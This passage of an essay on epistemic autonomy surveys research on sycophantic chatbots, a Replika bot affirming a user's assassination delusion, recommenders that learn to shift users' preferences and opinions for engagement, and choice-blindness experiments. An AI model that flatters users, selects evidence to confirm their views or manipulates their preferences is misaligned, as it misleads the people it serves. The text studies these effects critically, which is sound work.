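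A chatbot could make it easier or harder for Claire to revise her belief. She could ask it why the correlation exists and within seconds read about the effects of discrimination. But if it has stored her earlier opinions and its training rewarded agreement, it might instead give her better arguments for what she already thinks. Targeting and one-sided company are more dangerous when they are hidden, but the correlation misleads her even though it is not hidden. Coeckelbergh presents Claire's case as a thought experiment, so it illustrates how revision might become harder but does not measure by how much.

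*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) considers false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build up together. It draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend over people and the things they use. In a well-known example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps addresses in a notebook, which does for him what memory does for others. A chatbot can be used in the same way, but it also answers, and Osler thinks this double role makes it unusually seductive. People normally treat another person's agreement as a sign that they are right.

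Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained Sith assassin and had confided this in the preceding weeks to "Sarai", a Replika companion chatbot. Its replies affirmed the belief and assured him that he was "well trained". Osler claims that such systems can also sustain and elaborate false beliefs that users bring to them, though the case does not show that the chatbot caused the delusion. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) begins to model this mutual reinforcement between user and chatbot, using the chat logs of people who showed delusional thinking.

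When a married couple reconstruct a holiday together, each has memories of it and can correct the other. Sarai had no evidence about Chail's identity beyond what he typed, so its agreement added nothing to his grounds. Anyone who understands that a chatbot's training may reward agreement has higher-order evidence against treating its approval as confirmation, and opacity leaves users who lack this understanding worse off. Still, the knowledge may offer little protection. Osler notes that users can address a chatbot as if it were a person without believing that it is conscious. Someone experiencing a delusion may not respond to such evidence at all.

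### Three uses of a chatbot

These worries do not apply equally to everything people ask. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) propose that autonomy comes in degrees and typically has four features: working things out for oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's cognitive competences, and believing conscientiously. The same software can leave different users with very different amounts of autonomy. Nine-year-old Agnes has minimal autonomy when she uses Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, but if Agnes is instead a professional editor, her autonomy remains high, presumably because she can tell a good correction from a bad one.

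The four features also distinguish between one person's uses of a chatbot. Suppose the voter asks when the polling stations close, then asks for a summary of the dispute over rent control, and finally asks whether it is fair to make landlords bear the cost of keeping rents low.

| Feature | Closing time | Summary of the dispute | Moral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working it out herself | Hardly at all, but there is little to work out | Partly, if she weighs the arguments | Very little if she adopts the verdict, a good deal if she argues with it |
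| Trusting with good reason | Yes, if the chatbot is usually right about such facts | Only if she has grounds to think the summary covers both sides fairly | Doubtful, since there is no agreed list of correct answers to test it on |
| Using her competences | Yes, if she knows that chatbots can get times wrong | Yes for the arguments she reads, but she cannot assess missing ones | Yes, if she tries the stated principle on other cases |
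| Believing conscientiously | A glance at the city's website is enough | She should look at a second source | She should consider what a tenant and a landlord would each say |

Opacity scarcely matters for the closing time. The voter does little of the work herself, but nobody's self-government depends on working out polling hours, and she can find an error by checking the city's website. The summary is more open to hidden influence because every sentence can be accurate while the best case for one side is left out. A housing economist would notice the omission, as the editor would notice a bad correction, but the voter might not, and she may come away feeling well informed. Bracker and van Woudenberg describe a related condition, "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep an illusion of competence while becoming dependent.

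The moral question is the most difficult. Testers cannot establish that a chatbot is reliable about fairness as they can for polling hours, so the voter has to rely mostly on the argument it gives. That argument may have little to do with the verdict, as GPT-5.2's answers about the car illustrate. But she needs no special data to judge the argument. She can ask whether she would accept the same principle if it applied to bakers and the price of bread. If she still agrees after doing this, the verdict is hers much as one she took from a philosophy book would be. A full account of the chatbot's workings would not make the verdict any more her own if she adopted it without such reflection.

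### Chatbots that question people or choose their feeds

Some scholars think AI systems could give people more control over their beliefs. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) starts from a dilemma. People now face more decisions than they can handle well, so without help they become ineffective. If AI systems help by steering them, they get more done, but their priorities in life come less and less from themselves. Koralus borrows the phrase "autocomplete for life" to describe this prospect.

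Koralus mainly objects to the use of nudges on a huge scale. Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, argues that they are unavoidable because people always choose within some frame, such as a form with a default answer. Koralus replies that frames can arise without anyone designing them, as the layouts of many old cities did. Koralus also notes that systematic framing effects are hard to find, and cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to get published more easily. This weakens Koralus's own warning too, because if ordinary nudges do very little, AI would have to make them much more powerful before they threatened anyone's autonomy. Experiments on persuasion can partly test whether it does.

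As an alternative, Koralus proposes AI that questions people as Socrates did. If the voter asked whether rent control works, the system might ask whom she wants it to work for and what she would expect to see in a city where it had failed. She would have to find her own words, which reduces the risk Seidel describes, and her conclusion would rest on her own reasoning. Koralus also values decentralisation, in which many people learn and adapt separately. If millions of people accept the same answer from one system, they share its mistakes.

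Questions can also steer. If the chatbot asks about idle builders and empty plots, the voter will probably end up opposing rent control, but if it asks about pensioners who can no longer afford their homes, she may end up supporting it. Either way, she will feel that she reached her view alone. A slanted series of questions may be harder to notice than a slanted answer. To guard against this, it would help her to know what instructions the operator had given the chatbot, or that independent testers had found its questions balanced. She would not need to understand the neural network. Without either kind of information, she can ask the chatbot to question her from the opposite side.

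Lazar and colleagues propose replacing the feeds with agents, which are language models that can browse the web and operate other software. An agent would take instructions in ordinary words. The voter could ask for the best research on both sides of rent control and tell the agent to leave out quarrels. The agent would search blogs, journals and social networks and rank what it found by her stated aims, without needing a record of everything she clicks. It could also run outside the large platforms. Engineers would still have to find candidate items without a central store of data, keep computing costs down, represent people's preferences well, and prevent the agent from following instructions planted in web pages. Lazar and colleagues also expect that companies might just add language models to their existing feeds and keep collecting the same data.

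Their proposal depends on transparency more directly than Koralus's does, because it calls for an "inspectable, corrigible" record of each user's preferences. The voter could open her record, find an entry for liking posts critical of rent control, and delete it. On X, the corresponding information is a list of numbers she could not interpret. But a readable profile is another set of stated reasons, and the agent might rank articles by something the profile does not mention, just as religion affected Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. To check, someone would have to change one line of the profile, or one feature of the articles, and see whether the ranking changed as it should. Detecting small effects would take thousands of comparisons, so most users would have to rely on outside testers with access to the agent.

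## Mathematical models of filtered evidence and influenced users

Outside testers could discover a filter's selection rule and publish it. At least in simple cases, we can use probability theory to calculate how much a reader would gain from knowing the rule.

### Ten reports, five of them shown

Suppose ten reports each say whether rent caps reduced building in a city. Each has a 0.6 chance of being right, and they err independently. Five say yes and five say no. A reader who initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 sees only five of the reports. Software picks them by a slanted rule, showing four yes reports and one no report whenever the pool contains enough of each, as it does here.

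Bayes' rule tells her to compare how probable this display would be if the true answer were yes with how probable it would be if the answer were no. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, L. Since she started at 0.5, her new belief in yes is

L / (1 + L)

The two probabilities depend on how she thinks the reports reached her.

| What the reader assumes or sees | Probability if yes | Probability if no | L | Belief in yes |
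|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five are a random sample | 0.259 | 0.077 | 3.38 | 0.77 |
| The slanted rule chose them | 0.939 | 0.618 | 1.52 | 0.60 |
| Even odds on random and slanted selection | 0.599 | 0.347 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| She sees all ten reports | 0.201 | 0.201 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If she takes the five as a random sample, the chance of four yes reports is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259 if the answer is yes and 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.077 if it is no.

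A reader who knows the rule realises that she would see the same display whenever the pool of ten reports held between four and nine yes reports. She adds the binomial probabilities for those counts and finds that the chance of such a pool is 0.939 if each report has a 0.6 chance of being a yes, and 0.618 if each has a 0.4 chance.

A reader who is unsure how the reports were selected averages the figures for the two methods. The slanted rule produces a four-to-one split 78 per cent of the time, and random selection only 17 per cent. Seeing that split therefore raises her suspicion of slant from 50 to 82 per cent, and her belief ends up close to the informed reader's. For someone who sees all ten reports, the two sides cancel out.

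Telling the trusting reader the rule takes one sentence and lowers her belief from 0.77 to 0.60. Publishing the source code would help only if she, or someone she trusts, could work out the rule from it. Neither disclosure would lower her belief to 0.50, because that figure depends on the five reports she has not seen.

The informed reader still leans towards yes because the software cannot show four yes reports if the pool has only three, and such pools are more common when the answer is no. The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences) describes a similar case, in which a "clever arguer" is hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He says only true things but leaves out whatever hurts the sale. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that he cannot always make a convincing case for something false.

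This remaining evidence disappears as the pool grows. With twenty reports to choose from, the software could almost always find four that say yes, and the informed reader's belief would be 0.504, while the trusting reader's would still be 0.77. X's feed starts from a few thousand candidates, so if its selection were slanted this way, an informed reader would learn almost nothing from a one-sided set of posts about which side was right.

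Knowing the rule also lets her learn from what the software doesn't show. Suppose it shows as many yes reports as it can, up to four, and she sees three yes and two no. She can infer that the pool held only three yes reports, so her belief falls to 0.16, while the trusting reader's rises to 0.60.

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) shows that the trusting reader follows Bayes' rule exactly, but within a false model in which the selection is unrelated to the content. She would also arrive at 0.77 if she thought that no other reports existed. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) calls the resulting belief a "naive belief". Some real people seem to resemble the trusting reader, and others the informed reader. According to *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), most participants in an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke either ignored selection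 completely or allowed for it fully, and few fell in between.

The trusting reader could go over her five reports, find them all genuine and endorse her conclusion on reflection. If she then learned the rule, she would still think yes more likely than no, but she would be much less confident. A test of informed endorsement should therefore ask people how sure they are, since a yes-or-no answer would not show this change.

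Knowing the selection rule helps a reader only if she has the right rule. If the software had chosen at random, a reader who assumed the selection was slanted would settle on a probability of 0.60 when her evidence supported 0.77. A general warning that feeds are biased can therefore make some people's beliefs less accurate.

### Recommenders that change their users

In the example above, the software changed what the reader saw, but it did not change what she wanted or how she judged evidence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, model a recommender that also changes its users' preferences. They describe a user's preferences at time *t* by a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and the item she chooses by another list, *x*ₜ. Her engagement is the product of the two, which is high when the item matches her preferences. A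 recommender that plans ahead maximises

expected total engagement = E[ Σₜ *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ ]

The system can raise this total by finding items that suit the user better or by shifting her preferences towards something easier to supply. The formula does not penalize such a shift, so a system that completely replaced someone's preferences would score well as long as she stayed engaged.

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating these shifts before a company releases a recommender. They train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose, and use it to predict how preferences would develop under a different system. They compare the result with two outcomes they treat as safe, which are no change and the "natural" drift that would occur if the feed were random. A penalised recommender earns points for engagement as judged by the user's current preferences, her initial ones and her natural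 ones.

They tested this on simulated users. Some of the recommenders used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its long-run reward.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead by reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
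| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender achieved the most engagement, but with items that users would not have valued before it changed their preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company that sells advertising might consider it significant.

This result depends on the assumption that the simulated users' preferences drift towards whatever the feed makes convenient, and that some preferences make their choices easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a planning system would exploit this. Their experiment shows that the penalty can work if people change in this way, but not that they do. The choice of baseline is also open to dispute, since nobody normally reads a random feed. *Constructive Alignment*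 (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences relative to a baseline, and accepts that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) ask whether a recommender program would learn by itself to change a user's opinions. They trace a causal path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to her later clicks, and then to the program's reward. If changing her opinions can increase the reward, the program can learn to change them. They call this user tampering, and say that a program exploits it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

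In their simulation, a program recommends thirty articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user starts out clicking on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Each time a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, he becomes more likely to click on articles from his own. After training, the program used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify a left-wing user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed him mostly right-wing articles, although he seldom clicked on them. For the rest it showed him mostly left-wing articles, which he now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked.

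This strategy brought little advantage. A simple program that recommended ten articles at random and then kept to the most successful source earned a similar reward. Even so, training repeatedly led to tampering.

The result depends on the model's assumption about how readers react to opposing articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on polarisation research, but if reading the other side made people more moderate, the same strategy would lose clicks. The result also requires a program that plans ahead. X's formula adds up the predicted responses to one post at a time and has no term for the reader's future opinions. This removes the incentive to change her opinions now to get more responses later, though the one-step recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation also shifted preferences somewhat.

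The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' experiment form expectations about what the feed will show them, and these expectations help shape their preferences. But users in neither simulation learn what the system maximises or that it may be changing them, so the simulations don't show whether openness would make people harder to change.

### Whose endorsement counts

If a system changes people, it is unclear what it means for them to endorse the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, and rates each exposure at −100. If he became a believer, he would always want to see them and would rate each exposure at +100.

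Recommenders that plan ahead roughly maximise the real-time reward

E[ Σₜ *R*(θₜ) ]

where θₜ stands for the person's state of mind at time *t*, including his beliefs, and *R*(θₜ) is how he rates what happens at that time. If doing nothing scores 0, three exposures give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so turning Bob into a believer is the better plan. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, which means that no single plan is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach.

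They consider eight objectives and find a fault in each:

| What the system aims at | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfying the person at each moment | It pays to change Bob. |
| Satisfying the person as he is at the end | Any influence is acceptable if he approves of it afterwards. |
| Satisfying the person as he was at the start | He cannot outgrow his old views. |
| Satisfying the preferences he would have developed without the system | The system cannot help him improve on them, and may still influence him in unwanted ways. |
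| Satisfying him at each moment without altering how his preferences develop | Often the system may do nothing at all. |
| Satisfying him at the next step only | Clickbait can pay off immediately. |
| Satisfying one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which set that is. |
| Doing only what every possible version of him would prefer to having no system | If the versions disagree strongly, the system again does nothing. |

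Starting preferences are a poor guide for another reason. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Mathematics alone cannot settle which version of a person should decide. Suppose Bob dreads a statistics course that he will later be glad he took. His case could have exactly the same numbers as the conspiracy case, yet most people would approve of the influence. The ambiguity arises because Carroll and colleagues give no state of mind authority over the others. Anyone who gives one state authority removes the ambiguity, but has to defend that choice on non-mathematical grounds.

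This is a problem for tests of informed endorsement. Researchers could tell Bob exactly how the recommender changed him, and he might still be grateful for the change. The problem is less serious for beliefs than for tastes, because beliefs can be checked against evidence. The reader who was 77 per cent sure about rent caps was too confident, however much she approved of her view. But if a system also changes which sources Bob trusts, he may no longer accept the evidence that would correct him.

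### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a chatbot that selects evidence according to what the user has just said. The user reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule and starts at 0.5 on a yes/no question. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, choosing yes or no with probabilities that match her current belief.
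2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6.
3. It reports one piece. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it is false.
4. She updates her belief.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 per cent and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer at some point. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. If the user assumed that every reply was impartial, the rate was significantly higher even when only 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, the rate reached one half, and the outcome depended entirely on which opinion the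 user stated first.

A chatbot that could report only true evidence did less harm, but the rate still rose with sycophancy because the chatbot could choose which true evidence to mention.

Knowing about the sycophancy protects the user considerably but not completely. In another version of the model, she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how often it is. The rate of false certainty was much lower at every level of sycophancy, but it was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 per cent, the rate fell because the sycophancy became easy to detect. The informed user was more likely to become falsely certain with a chatbot that selected true evidence than with one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

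Bayes' rule limits the remaining danger. If the informed user's starting assumptions about chatbots are correct, she is right at least 99 per cent of the times she becomes 99 per cent sure of something. So when the true answer is yes, her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of no is at most 1 in 99, averaged over chatbots with all levels of sycophancy. This guarantee does not hold for a user who wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial. Even small rates matter with so many users, since 0.1 per cent of a billion people is a million.

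The result for the unsuspecting user depends on her false belief that the replies are impartial. The informed user remains at risk because she cannot tell which replies are sycophantic and has no other source. If she also read a newspaper, as Miller and Record would advise, its independent evidence would tend to pull her back towards the truth. The results also depend on the choice of equations. In the model of *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), flattery amplifies a person's initial leaning only beyond a critical threshold, whereas Chandra and colleagues found that even the lowest level of sycophancy they tried raised the risk.

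Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a chatbot that invents examples that would be typical if the user's current hypothesis were true. The user treats these examples as fresh evidence about the world. They prove that the average belief in each hypothesis across many users does not change, while each user becomes increasingly certain. If everyone initially gives a wrong explanation a 30 per cent chance, about 30 per cent of them will eventually be convinced of it. The proof depends on users not knowing where the examples come from.

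Batista and Griffiths also tested the idea on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with help from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of those who used default GPT-5.1, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who received random sequences of even numbers. Among participants given examples chosen to confirm their guess, 8.4 per cent found it, compared with 14.1 per cent of those given examples chosen to contradict their guess, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the general claim that the selection of evidence matters than to the specific prediction that confirming examples hinder discovery.

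Real chatbots also give people information and help them think, which these models barely represent. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a measurably sycophantic chatbot still made people's choices less polarised on average, and more accurate where there was a correct answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic made the reduction in polarisation smaller.

### Less reason to learn

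Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe how AI advice could reduce shared knowledge even if the advice were accurate and people knew exactly how accurate it was. In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who make an effort to learn gain both, and the general knowledge adds to a stock that everyone shares. When AI supplies advice about each person's circumstances, people make less effort and the shared stock shrinks. For example, if the voter simply asks a chatbot what rent control would mean for her flat, she may learn little about housing markets that she could pass on to her neighbours.

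General knowledge eventually falls to zero if the AI is accurate enough and a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 4 per cent. If effort is less responsive, general knowledge shrinks but does not vanish. Greater accuracy may make people better off at first, but beyond some point it makes them worse off.

This result depends on several assumptions holding together. In the model, people ignore how their learning benefits others, and advice about their own circumstances is worthless without general knowledge. In the basic version, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention its role in designing new proteins. When they let AI produce some general knowledge, the stock of it no longer falls all the way to zero.

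As a remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues consider making the AI's advice less precise, so that people still have a reason to learn. In their model, explaining how the system works would not help, because people already know how much to trust it.

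## Laboratory tests of whether people know why they believe things

The Bayesian readers in these models know exactly which evidence changed their minds and by how much. The argument from opacity assumes that real people could similarly trace and assess the sources of their beliefs if the systems were open. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1970s in experiments that involve no feeds or chatbots.

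### Influences that people overlook

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which researchers influenced people's responses and then asked what had affected them. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty per cent picked the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the knit, sheerness or workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

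In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and later answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the target answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Students explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

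In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a lecturer who had a foreign accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other, and students who saw the cold version found his accent more irritating. Since the accent was the same in both, his manner must have affected how they judged it. But some of these students believed the reverse, that the accent had made them like him less.

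Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their responses. When asked for a cause, people pick one that seems plausible, and most find a good knit a more plausible reason for choosing a garment than its place in a row. In support of this, outsiders who only heard an experiment described tended to name the same causes as the participants.

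Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also reanalysed one of the supporting experiments and found that its participants had some access to what had influenced them. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon, whom *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes, argued in 1984 that verbal reports were a rich source of data. In the stocking experiment, the pairs were identical, so the knit cannot explain any shopper's preference, but it is impossible to tell from the percentages which shoppers the position affected.

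### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test individuals:

1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant points to the one he or she finds more attractive.
2. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the chosen one across the table. On some trials he has hidden a copy of the other face behind it, and he slides that across instead, covering the original with his sleeve.
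3. The participant picks up the photograph and explains the choice.

Each of 120 participants chose between two faces in 15 pairs of photographs, and the experimenter switched the chosen photograph three times. Excluding two participants who saw how the trick worked left 354 switches. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these at the time, and at most 26 per cent including those they pointed out in interviews afterwards. They noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike.

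Raters found the explanations that followed a switch as confident, detailed and emotional as the others, without knowing which were which. Some participants cited a feature found only in the face they had rejected, which cannot have been their reason for choosing the other one. This is confabulation, giving a false account without meaning to deceive. Others described the face they had chosen, for instance by mentioning a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice "choice blindness". When the researchers described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted the switch.

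The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched the jam or tea that supermarket customers had just chosen. The customers noticed no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### Arguing for the opposite opinion

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people keep track of their moral opinions even if they forget which stranger's face they preferred. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a loose slip of paper. When participants turned the first page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning.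 Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail on a large scale now found her rating beside a statement that they should. The experimenter asked participants to read aloud three statements, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings.

Participants noticed about 47 per cent of the reversals, either correcting them at the time or saying afterwards that they had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants noticed reversals more often when their ratings were more extreme, but still missed 31 per cent when they had chosen the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than others.

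Participants in this study learned about the trick straight away, so it was unclear whether their new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested this in two experiments at Lund University, with 140 and 232 people. Participants marked on a tablet how much they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning Swedish schools to state control. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these to the other side of the scale, and participants could correct any answer by pressing a button. Half of the participants only read out their position, while the others also gave reasons for it. Everyone rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

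Participants accepted 52 per cent of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50 per cent in the second. The table shows how many points their opinions then moved towards the false answer on a 100-point scale. These figures come from a statistical model that combines both experiments.

| What the participant did | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and read it out | 19.6 | 10.5 |
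| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected it after reading it out | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it and gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |

These figures exaggerate the effect of the false answers. People were less confident from the start about the opinions whose reversal they accepted, and such opinions may drift more anyway. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so a safer comparison is between all altered answers, including the corrected ones, and the unaltered ones. By this measure, the false answers moved opinions by 12 or 13 points at first. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The extra effect of giving reasons is also less certain than it appears in the table. It was not statistically significant across all altered answers in either experiment, and among people who accepted a false answer, those who talked for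 longer did not shift noticeably more.

Participants who scored well on three short puzzles that tempt people into a wrong first answer were better at correcting false answers. Being more involved in politics made no difference.

Changing a few answers may not change a larger judgement. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), researchers altered voters' answers so that their ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump moved towards the middle of the scale. The voters rarely noticed and justified their apparent open-mindedness, but their final ratings of the two candidates' competence were similar to a control group's.

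### Low stakes and polite silence

Participants in these experiments had little to lose by being wrong about a face or a jam, but greater personal relevance does not always help. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) reports that it made no difference among young people. The political experiments used current issues, and Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* (2020) describes further studies close to real elections, but participants did not have to act on their answers. People corrected strong, confident opinions more often, so the results apply best to opinions as new as the voter's view of rent control.

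Participants may also notice a switch and say nothing, because they trust the experimenter or do not want to embarrass him. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues gave 77 students a computer version of the face task. Partway through, most of them saw a fake error message, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted competent with some students and incompetent with others, while a control group saw no error. On the next switch, 44 per cent of those who had met the incompetent researcher reported that they had chosen the other face, compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the competent one and 13 per cent of the control group. By the last switch, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

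Trust in the experimenter therefore explains some of the low detection rates, but more than half of the students who had just watched him fumble still reported nothing. Johansson and colleagues had expected most people to spot the switches immediately if they were looking for them. In a later doctoral thesis, Vogel found that people missed false feedback even after being told to look for it.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents a more serious challenge. The researchers asked 64 people to choose between images on a screen, switched 8 of their 30 choices, and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened on switched trials whether or not the participant reported anything. Participants also said afterwards that they had noticed switches without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people usually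 detect the switch but hesitate to say so.

That may be true of many face experiments, but people's pupils can widen at something unexpected without their working out what it was. The evidence on switches that participants never reported, even afterwards, is also thin, because only 11 people in the first of the two experiments provided usable data on them. Politeness does not easily explain the Lund results either, because a participant who had noticed the false answer and kept quiet could have gone back to her real opinion on paper a week later. Some people may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had said aloud, but opinions also shifted among those who had given no reasons.

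### Whether guided recall helps

If people confabulate because they answer too quickly, careful reflection might help them. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students. After one of the three switches, the experimenter handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting her look at it. He asked her to recall the moment she first saw the two faces, then describe what she had looked at and how she had compared them. He never asked why she had chosen as she did, because people tend to answer that question with justifications.

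Students detected 20 of 25 switches after such an interview, compared with 16 of 48 without one, even though the interviewed students had to remember the face for much longer. But the interviewer knew which photographs he had switched and may have given hints without meaning to. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this arrangement by saying that Johansson's experimenters also knew, and they say they checked the recordings for hints about the faces.

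Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable. This goes further than the detection rates, which show only that the students remembered the face. A shopper could remember every pair of stockings and still not realise that their position had affected her choice. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to compare what people say with an independent record. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes to see whether they looked where they say they did.

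Guided recall could help the voter distinguish what she thought before the campaign from what she thinks now. She might remember that she first worried about repairs and that the argument about builders came later, from a post. But she could not learn through recall why the software showed her that post or what it left out.

### Causes, reasons and openness

Knowing what caused a belief is different from being able to defend it. A woman may know that she opposes rent control because her parents were landlords, yet have no argument for her view. By contrast, many of the participants who accepted reversed statements could defend an opinion, perhaps with good arguments, without knowing that it came from a paper slip.

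The experiments do little to weaken the case that people's beliefs are justified if, as Ambardekar replied to Kornblith, people can weigh their evidence without knowing what caused their opinion. They pose a bigger challenge to the idea that endorsing a belief makes it one's own, because participants considered their reasons and endorsed opinions that a researcher had planted minutes earlier. Anyone who denies that these opinions were really the participants' own has to appeal to something other than endorsement, such as how participants acquired the opinions or whether they would keep them after learning about the trick. Strandberg and colleagues did not test whether participants would keep them, because they revealed the trick only after the last questionnaire.

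One could take these findings to mean that opacity matters little. The order of the stockings was in plain view, but shoppers still did not recognize its effect on their choices. If people cannot tell which visible things affect them, revealing how a feed works would not give them that ability, and keeping it hidden would leave them no worse off.

The first half of this argument is sound, but the conclusion does not follow. Disclosure can give people facts they could not find by introspection, such as what a filter leaves out. The reader of the five reports on rent caps should become less confident when she learns the selection rule, and she can do so without knowing how strongly each report affected her. People who are bad at detecting what influences them may need this information even more.

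The same evidence can also be taken to show that poor self-knowledge leaves people open to covert influence. People who supply their own reasons for a planted opinion have little cause to suspect that anyone planted it. The 84 per cent who were sure they would notice a switch are unlikely to be watching for one. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users could have a similar effect by accident. If it wrongly recorded that the voter opposed rent control and mentioned this in passing, she might accept the opinion as hers and start defending it. The Lund experiments make this plausible, although the false answers there appeared on a questionnaire that people had filled in minutes before.

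This second reading is more convincing, but it does not show that secrecy in itself makes people easier to influence. It does suggest that telling users the measured effect of a ranking would help more than a general warning. Someone who reads that ranking can affect opinions may well decide, like the shoppers, that it did not affect hers. Researchers discovered the effect of position by comparing many people's choices, which no shopper could have done by examining her own mind. A platform or an outside tester could make the same kind of comparison and tell users how far a ranking had shifted the opinions of people like them.

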